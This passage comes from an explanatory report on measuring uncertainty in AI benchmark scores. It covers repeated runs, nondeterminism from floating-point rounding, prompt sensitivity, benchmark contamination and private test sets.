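The estimated scores were similar under all the methods. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the questions in GPQA Diamond but not on the wider population of such questions, because intervals for generalized accuracy are wider.

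The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A typical mixed model assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve and that difficulty and ability add up in log-odds. Both assumptions could be false for a real benchmark. If a tenth of the answer keys were wrong, for example, strong models would nearly always be marked wrong on those items, and that cluster of items wouldn't fit a bell curve. NIST found that a well-specified mixed model gives correct results, and notes that testers can check some of the assumptions against the data. When the checks fail or nobody has done them, the wider intervals from item averages are safer.

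Mixed models also estimate the difficulty of every item. On GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that models and people may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. The estimates don't show which explanation is right, but a reviewer could use them to decide which questions to check first.

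A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied for different reasons. On "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, the models tended to give consistent results on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one. Asking each question several times would therefore improve the estimate more on the fallacy task, while the penguin task would benefit more from new questions.

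### Hierarchical models for small groups

Many benchmarks report scores for subjects or tasks with only a few items each. According to Bowyer and colleagues, FrontierMath divides about 300 problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A score based on so few problems is nearly meaningless by itself.

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the categories together. It assumes that their true accuracies vary around a common average, estimates from the data how much they vary, and pulls each category's estimate toward the average. The pull is strongest for categories with few items. Suppose a language model scores 60% overall and gets all three problems in one category right. If, based on the other categories, the common average counts as much as ten items at 60%, the estimate for this category is (3 + 6)/(3 + 10), or 69%, instead of 100%.

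The method suits tests with several levels, such as repeated attempts at tasks from different subjects, and it can give usable estimates when each part has little data. But it can mislead if a category is unusual. If a model was trained specially on one branch of mathematics, its 100% score there might be accurate, but the hierarchical estimate would be too low until there were enough problems to outweigh the average.

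### When results vary more than the model predicts

If a model has a 50% chance on an item, the number of right answers in 10 attempts should follow a binomial distribution, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.6. When researchers fit a Rasch model to repeated attempts, the real counts often vary more than this. A Beta-binomial model allows for it by letting the chance of success itself vary around the value that the Rasch model predicts. It multiplies the binomial variance for K attempts by

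(κ + K) / (κ + 1)

where κ is a number estimated from the data. A large κ gives almost no extra variation. With 10 attempts and a κ of 4, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 2.6.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added this term to a Rasch model for AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. With the term, the Rasch model fitted both datasets much better. The ranking of the language models hardly changed, but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* reports a similar improvement in fit, of more than seven times its standard error.

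Extra variation can appear even when one attempt doesn't influence the next. A Rasch model might predict a 50% chance of success for every model of a certain ability, but if the item requires a particular technique, one of those models may always succeed and another always fail. Their repeated attempts would then be more consistent than a 50% chance implies. The Beta-binomial term covers both this mismatch and real changes from run to run, so a better fit doesn't show which one caused the variation. In either case, an interval that ignores the extra variation is too narrow.

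### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of items. This is useful for following progress over several years, because no single benchmark can do it. Old benchmarks are saturated, and early models score close to zero on new ones. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

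score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Software finds the values that best match all the published scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks, as model C did in the earlier example. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so when Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values set the scale for all the others.

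The precision of a model's index depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is 10 points more capable scores 73%. Raising the score from 50% to 51% raises the estimated capability by 0.4 points, but raising it from 98% to 99% raises the estimate by 7 points. On a small, saturated benchmark, a single error in the answer key could therefore matter more than real progress. A new model tested only on easy benchmarks has a very uncertain index, even if its scores are precise.

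Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its index with a form of bootstrap, resampling the benchmark data and refitting the index. This shows how much a model's position depends on the particular results included, but it doesn't test the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. A model excellent at mathematics and mediocre at law could have the same index as one with the opposite strengths, and the first model's index would rise if Epoch AI added more mathematics benchmarks. Differences between harnesses can also affect the index.

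## Experiments that repeat the same test

Formulas and simulations predict how much a score should vary by chance. Testers can measure part of that variation directly by running a model on the same items many times. Each run normally uses a different seed, a number that determines the software's random choices of tokens.

### How far scores move from run to run

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems from an easier contest) and a set of 500 problems from MATH.

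"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, but the 15 is probably the difference between a model's best and worst runs. If a model answers 30 items independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points, and reaches that only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. The paper's results table mostly gives standard deviations of 2 to 9 points for the AIME and AMC tests.

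That table comes from a second round of tests, with ten runs on each AIME and AMC test and three on the MATH problems. The rows below show a small DeepSeek model and two models that other developers made by training it further. The standard deviation of single runs is in parentheses.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% (4.8) | 22.3% (5.2) | 84.9% (0.3) |
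| Open-RS2 | 31.3% (7.7) | 22.7% (5.6) | 84.1% (0.2) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% (6.6) | 30.3% (4.3) | 87.8% (1.0) |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models over the DeepSeek model, although the Open-RS developers had reported large gains. On AIME 2024, Open-RS2 leads the DeepSeek model by 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points, with a standard error of 2.6, appears real. But if each model had been run on the test only once, the DeepSeek model would have outscored DeepScaleR about 15% of the time.

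Scores on the 500 MATH problems varied much less, as theory predicts for a larger test. Most standard deviations were below 2 points, but two weak models had 5.5 and 6.5. If the answers to 500 items are independent, the standard deviation should be at most about 2.2. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but that can't explain a value as high as 6.5. Something may have affected whole runs, such as a fault in extracting the answers, or the table may contain an error.

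Chance can even reverse a result. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to test models for particular applications, reports that the difference between two setups went from +23.3 to −9.3 points when the testers repeated the same experiment.

### The spread of runs and the error of their average

The standard deviation of single runs measures how far one run typically falls from the average. The standard error measures how precisely the tester knows that average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, the standard deviation is 4.8 points and the standard error of the ten-run average is 1.5 points. More runs reduce the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same, because single runs still vary as much.

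Papers often print either the standard deviation or the standard error after a "±" sign, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. Someone who took the standard deviation of 4.8 for a standard error would think the average was about a third as precise as it is. The standard error also applies only to accuracy on these 30 problems, since all ten runs used the same ones.

The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and a few runs don't determine it well. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, ran most of 35 model configurations eight times on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. For R runs, the relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is approximately

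1 / √( 2(R − 1) )

If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from eight runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√14, or 27%. Reducing this to 10% would take 51 runs. If eight runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 3.3 to 10.2 points. If one model has a standard deviation of 3 points over eight runs and another has 4, they may well be equally consistent.

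The 95% interval for the average must also be wider when there are few runs. With eight runs, it extends 2.36 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

A few runs can also agree by luck. In another case from *Beyond Leaderboards*, the testers ran two setups five times each, paired the runs in order, and calculated the difference in score for each pair. All five differences were exactly 2.86 points, but the order of the runs was arbitrary, and pairing them differently gave differences up to 5.71 points apart. A tester who has the score for every item can avoid much of this problem by estimating the variation within each item, as Wang recommends.

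### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Thinking Machines got different texts from identical requests at temperature 0 because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Computers usually keep more digits than this, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

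Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, and every result was identical. Many people had thought repeated tests gave different results because a chip's thousands of small processors finish at slightly different times, so it adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The experiment showed that this isn't the main cause.

The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Fixing the seed doesn't help. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, and that removing the effects of batching requires changing the server's calculations.

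Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of rounding that swapped two close tokens. In one run, a model assigned "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore wrote a different word. (The paper's later title is *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

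Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They repeated the test in several number formats, including BF16 and FP32. BF16 is a common 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits, and FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 combinations, in points.

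| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | 500 MATH problems, BF16 | 500 MATH problems, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning, which gives them more chances to reach a near tie. The Qwen-based model's wording diverged at some point on over 90% of the MATH problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. Its AIME score at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, larger than the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model with random sampling.

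Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling and concluded that BF16 may require substantially more runs than FP32. Their AIME results for this model give that conclusion little support. Across six hardware setups, averages of 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. For averages of 64 runs, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Single runs had a standard deviation of 6.3, so sampling alone would produce about 1.6 for averages of 16 runs and 0.8 for averages of 64. Rounding can stop a fixed seed from reproducing a run, but it seems to add little to the variation that sampling causes.

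### Removing the variation

Keeping the order of addition the same for every batch removes this variation but makes the server slower. In one test by Thinking Machines, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. The same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

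Keeping the order of addition fixed stops changes in load from altering results on one system, but a different chip or software version can still give a different result. Calculating in FP32 also keeps results consistent across different hardware in nearly all cases, because the rounding differences become too small to change most tokens. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's numbers in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent.

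A reproducible run is useful for finding a bug or checking someone else's result, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. If two tokens are nearly tied and a deterministic server picks the one that leads to a wrong answer, it will repeat that mistake on every run.

### Hardware and time limits

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different chips and memory. On AIME 2024, average scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for the 7B DeepSeek model. Some of this variation is probably chance. If each average comes from ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five clusters should differ by about 4 points even when the hardware has no effect. The 8-point gap is some evidence of a real difference between clusters, while the 6-point gap could easily be luck.

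Time limits are another source of variation in coding tests. In Zhou and colleagues' study of 99 programming problems, 7.3% of runs failed because the program took too long. The website that judged the programs can measure slightly different times for the same code, so a program near the limit may pass once and fail the next time. Some of the variation that the study attributes to the models therefore comes from the website's timing.

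Repeating a request can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If the company's server stores the first answer and returns it for the next four requests, the five responses come from only one attempt. Zhou and colleagues did not check for this.

### How large answer noise is compared with item noise

Repeated runs separate answer noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same item, from item noise, the variation due to the choice of items. The 7B DeepSeek model scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs, which implies that answer noise makes up about half the variance of a single run. The next table applies the variance formula from sampling theory to this model.

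| Runs | Standard error on these 30 problems | Standard error for new problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 3.6 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |

When a score is used to estimate accuracy on new problems, the first few runs provide most of the possible reduction in standard error. Going from 10 runs to 64 lowers it by only 0.3 points, because the test still has only 30 problems.

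In Zhou and colleagues' coding data, variation between a model's answers to the same problem made up about a quarter of the variance for the median model. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by at most 23% for any model in their main analysis. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a margin of error of about 9 points for new problems but only 2 points for the 99 problems tested.

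How much of the ranking is reliable also depends on whether the results are meant to apply to new problems or only to those 99. For new problems, 3 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models were significant. The top three models were indistinguishable, and most models' ranks were uncertain by two to four places. For the 99 problems alone, the study's published figures imply that about 9 of the 15 gaps are significant.

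Wang seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that answer noise is usually larger than item noise. But Wang compares pairs of models on the same items, which cancels much of the item noise. Suppose two models each have an item variance of 0.15 and an answer variance of 0.05, so answer noise is a quarter of the total variance for either model alone. If their expected scores have a correlation of 0.9 across items, the item variance of the difference is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.03. The answer variances add up to 0.10, which is 77% of the variance of the difference.

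The low temperature Zhou and colleagues used also explains part of the difference, since Wang found that answer noise tends to dominate at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.

Repeats therefore help much more when comparing similar models than when estimating one model's score. Wang estimates that a typical paired comparison on HumanEval needs a gap of about 8 points to be significant when each model answers each problem once, but only 2 to 4 points when many answers to each problem are averaged. The gain can be even larger for two versions of the same model. In one such comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of items was about a sixth of that from variation between answers, so averaging 36 answers per item would make it possible to detect differences a quarter as large.

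### Models that succeed only sometimes

Repeated runs also show whether a model can do a task reliably. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that require a long series of calls to other software. Every model completed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The ranking mostly reflected how consistently the models completed tasks they could do.

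The strongest models lost 1.8 to 3.8 points when they were scored on getting all five attempts right instead of on average accuracy, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3 points. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark on cause and effect in data analysis, found a similar pattern when models attempted each of 45 tasks ten times. GPT-6 Astra's success on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer barely depended on the number of attempts. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B came close to it when one success in five was enough, but fell well behind when all five had to be right. Astra was less consistent when it had to give a range for an unknown quantity, and its worst answers were much worse than its typical ones.

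Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models, with five runs per task. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the newer results, because the Princeton measure of reliability also covers how well models handle reworded instructions and predict their own failures.

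A model can be consistent without being correct, for example by giving the same wrong answer five times. Repeating a test also can't reveal errors in its answer key or show whether its items measure the intended ability. Princeton researchers found such answer-key errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

### How many runs to do

The studies recommend or use different numbers of runs because they have different aims.

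| Study | Number of runs | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Leaderboards* | At least 2 per setup | Avoid basing a claim on a single run |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 or 3 at first | Measure answer noise, then decide whether to continue |
| Princeton University | 5 per task | Measure consistency |
| Roig | 8 as standard | Measure the average and its spread |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | At least 10 on small tests | Get a stable average |

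*MGSM-Pro* (2026) also found that five evaluations were enough to stabilize the rankings, though it changed the numbers in the problems each time. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated each prompt about 100 times on data-science tasks to see the full range of a model's responses. That many repeats are useful when results on individual tasks matter. If a model succeeds on a task 90% of the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is 3 percentage points with 100 attempts and 9.5 with ten.

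Ten runs are a sensible minimum for AIME, but the right number depends on the benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues used three runs on the 500 MATH problems, where scores vary much less from run to run.

A short pilot gives a rough idea of how many runs a test needs. The number of runs needed to reach a chosen standard error on the same items is the square of the ratio of the single-run standard deviation to that standard error. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a standard error of 1 point takes 25 runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, one run is enough, though a second is necessary to measure the variation. When the claim is about new problems, a tester should usually stop repeating runs much earlier and spend the remaining money on more items.

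## Experiments that change the questions or the test setup

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when the test stays the same. A researcher can also change only one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the prompt, and test the model again to find out whether the score depends on it. Similar experiments can show whether a model learned the answers to a public benchmark in training.

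### Wording, option order and answer format

In an early experiment in 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as the spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B changed by up to 76 points. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites this work as a reason to treat the prompt as part of the experiment. Models of that time also tended to favour answer options in certain positions, such as the first or the last, regardless of their content.

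Reasoning models' scores can change much less when the prompt or the order of the options changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models from 2025 on 1,037 past questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Ku asked only for the answer in a minimal prompt, told the model to act as a top instructor and follow a set method in an expert prompt, and required a single letter in a strict prompt. Ku also shuffled the five options. The table gives the scores of four of the models.

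| Model | Minimal prompt | Expert prompt | Strict prompt | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 57.5% |

None of the eight overall scores changed significantly, but a test that was too small could also give that result. Ku therefore also ran an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin (here, 2 points). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed for every pair of prompts. The two small DeepSeek models passed for none, because their answers were too noisy.

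Average scores barely changed, even for the small models, which had more room to improve than the strong models, whose scores were already close to 100%. Shuffling the options changed the 7B model's result on 30% of the questions, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Most of these changes are probably random variation, since the model gave the same answer five times in a row to only 35% of the questions.

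On Ku's smaller test of 77 questions, the 8B model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts. This difference was significant (p = 0.01) but disappeared on the larger set. Among eight models, one result like this is not very surprising.

Prompts probably affect reasoning models less because these models work through the question before they reply, whatever the prompt asks for. When Ku turned this reasoning off, GPT-5's score on the larger set fell by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's fell by 2.5.

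Prompts can still matter a lot when the answer has to be in a strict format. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested 13 models on spatial reasoning with and without a prompt to reason first. On one level of the test, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43%. On the hardest level, it lowered most of the open models' scores by 14 to 27 points. The answers had to be in JSON, a structured data format, and the reasoning often left too few tokens to complete it. The share of Mistral-7B's replies that were valid JSON fell from 70% to 7%. A drop like that is almost no evidence about spatial reasoning. The choice between ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses also changed a score by tens of points.

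*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy fell when 34 models received paraphrased benchmark questions, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Accuracy may have fallen because the models had memorized the original wording or because the paraphrases were less clear.

### A freshly written twin

If a model has memorized part of a public benchmark, its score on that benchmark should be higher than its score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. To check for this, a researcher can write such questions, keep them out of training data and compare the two scores.

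In 2024, Scale AI built GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new grade-school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, the two sets matched in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and several model families did worse at every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

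The twin benchmark contains different items from the original, so the comparison is unpaired. Suppose a model scores 90% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 84% on the twin's 1,000 new problems. The standard error of the 6-point gap is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. With a similar standard error, a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Even a gap that is clearly not due to chance has other possible explanations. The twin may be harder in some way nobody thought to match, or the model may have learned GSM8K's style of question without having seen the items. *Excess Separability* proposes checking the match with a simple classifier that uses superficial features to predict which set each question came from. If the classifier is right only about half the time, the match is probably good.

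Ku made a similar comparison with newer models, using 77 questions from an LSAT given in April 2025, after the stated end of every model's training data, and 1,037 older questions that could have been in that data. The six strong models' scores on the two sets differed by less than 3 points and were not always higher on the older questions. This is some evidence against memorization, but it isn't strong, because a model that can already answer 97% of the questions has little to gain from remembering them, and 77 questions are too few to detect a small gap.

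### Changed numbers, irrelevant facts and easier puzzles

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. A later analysis in ICLR Blogposts found only weak evidence of a general decline on these rewritten problems.

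Adding an irrelevant fact had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models answered 185. On problems like this, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell by about 17 points, and that of a small Microsoft model fell by about 65.

Critics object that the altered items may be harder. Larger numbers make the arithmetic more difficult, and an irrelevant fact can make a question ambiguous. School problems rarely include useless information, so a student might reasonably assume that the small kiwis should be left out of the total.

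One reply is to make the items easier instead. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) introduced UNPUZZLES, well-known puzzles changed so that the answer is trivial. For instance, a farmer who has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river might have a boat with room for all of them. Leading models often failed these puzzles, even when they could solve other problems that needed the same logic but had a different story. Extra difficulty can't explain these failures, but a model might have treated the change as a typo and answered the familiar puzzle, as some people would.

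Other tests of models from 2025 found the same weakness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) slightly changed logic puzzles and reported that eleven leading models often repeated reasoning that fitted only the original puzzles. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested open models trained to imitate stronger reasoning models on six versions of one simple puzzle, with 100 attempts at each version. Success rates varied widely between versions that needed the same reasoning, although these models still did much better on average than ordinary language models.

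A test from late 2026 suggests that the problem persists in programming. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the automatic checks to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and changed tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both drops are probably too large to be due to chance. However, an unusual requirement may make a task harder for any programmer, so the drops could overstate how much the models relied on knowing the original tasks.

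### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combined altered questions with repeated attempts. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on November 24, 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

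The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 questions include an image and 228 are text only.

A seed question had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each tried the question four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. This last requirement is fairly lenient. If every model had a 5% chance of failing a question on each try, and the tries were independent, the question would still meet the requirement 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

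Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the main measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure of a model's best performance in four attempts, so they could do every kind of task in the benchmark, but not every time.

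GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on both measures, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families and the weakest model 18.6%. If Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

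Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text and symbols, perhaps because it can't recover visual details the model missed.

The results don't show how often leading models fail on simple questions in general, because the questions were chosen to include ones that models get wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, even though a seed question was kept only if at least three of its four raters got it right. The best models scored higher than the human average on a single attempt. Astra's drop from 98% to 92% is still useful to know, because it comes from repeating and slightly changing the same tasks, and a company that automates a task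 needs it to work every time.

### Detecting contamination

Developers can search their training data for benchmark items, usually by looking for long runs of words that appear in both. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations. It can also flag harmless matches, such as a famous passage that a question quotes. Outsiders can rarely do this search because most companies keep their training data private, though the data for a few open models, such as OLMo, is public.

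Without access to the training data, a tester has to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One sign is that the model assigns an unusually high probability to a benchmark's text, but the text may just be easy to predict. Another is that it can complete a question from the first half, although the first half is often enough to work out the rest. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of items and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess them. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new items correctly, probably because the answer options followed a pattern.

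*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a test that is harder to pass by guessing. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the coding test HumanEval, in one case reproducing a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

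The study then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. The next table shows three of its results, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on items that did not leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
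| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

The adjusted score mostly measures how many items leaked, because it counts every leaked item as one the model would otherwise have failed. ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it did not write out, so the adjusted score is probably far too low. But those items may have been in the training data too, which could make the last column too high, so measuring the model's ability would require new items.

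The strict matching rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, yet the rule flagged only 6% of it as leaked from ERNIE, presumably because its reference solutions differ. The rule can also produce false positives. It flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked from each of the four models, but WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can write one by slightly changing the other.

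Contamination can also involve the hidden tests that check an agent's work. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. One task is to write a harmony in the style of Bach. The task gives no vocal ranges, but the model listed the four ranges that the tests check. A model could guess some rules like this, since music textbooks give standard ranges. But when the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model still followed the old rule, which guessing does not easily explain.

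*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a check that needs only published scores. If scores on one benchmark rise more after its release than scores on other benchmarks predict, contamination is a possible cause, but training models on the same skill without the test items would produce the same pattern.

### Keeping items out of the training data

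A tester can limit a benchmark to questions published after a model's training data ends, such as the latest AIME problems. This relies on the developer giving the correct date and not adding newer data later. A new question may also closely copy an old one, and a model with web search can find recently published answers. The questions need constant replacement, so scores from different years come from different tests.

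Keeping the items private protects them for longer. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a private test set, publishes only examples that don't count towards the score. It also lists milder measures, such as encrypting the test data or getting developers to promise not to train on it. But other researchers can't fully reproduce results on private items, and developers can still train on similar items, as with ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles.

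In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a public programme of this kind, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organizations supply datasets they have never released, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models on the withheld data. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that gives a measure of uncertainty with each score, and eventually to run hundreds of tests. The programme began with three tests and results for one model.

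A neutral tester removes one conflict of interest, because neither the developer nor a paying customer holds the questions. So far, the programme provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning benchmarks, since NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page describes the first three tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

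### Including the wording in the interval

An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the effect of the prompt, because the wording never changes during the test. To include the effect, a tester can treat the prompt as something to sample, like the items. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across reasonable prompts, apart from other noise, and P the number of prompts drawn at random. Then approximately

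SE(total) = √( SE² + s²/P )

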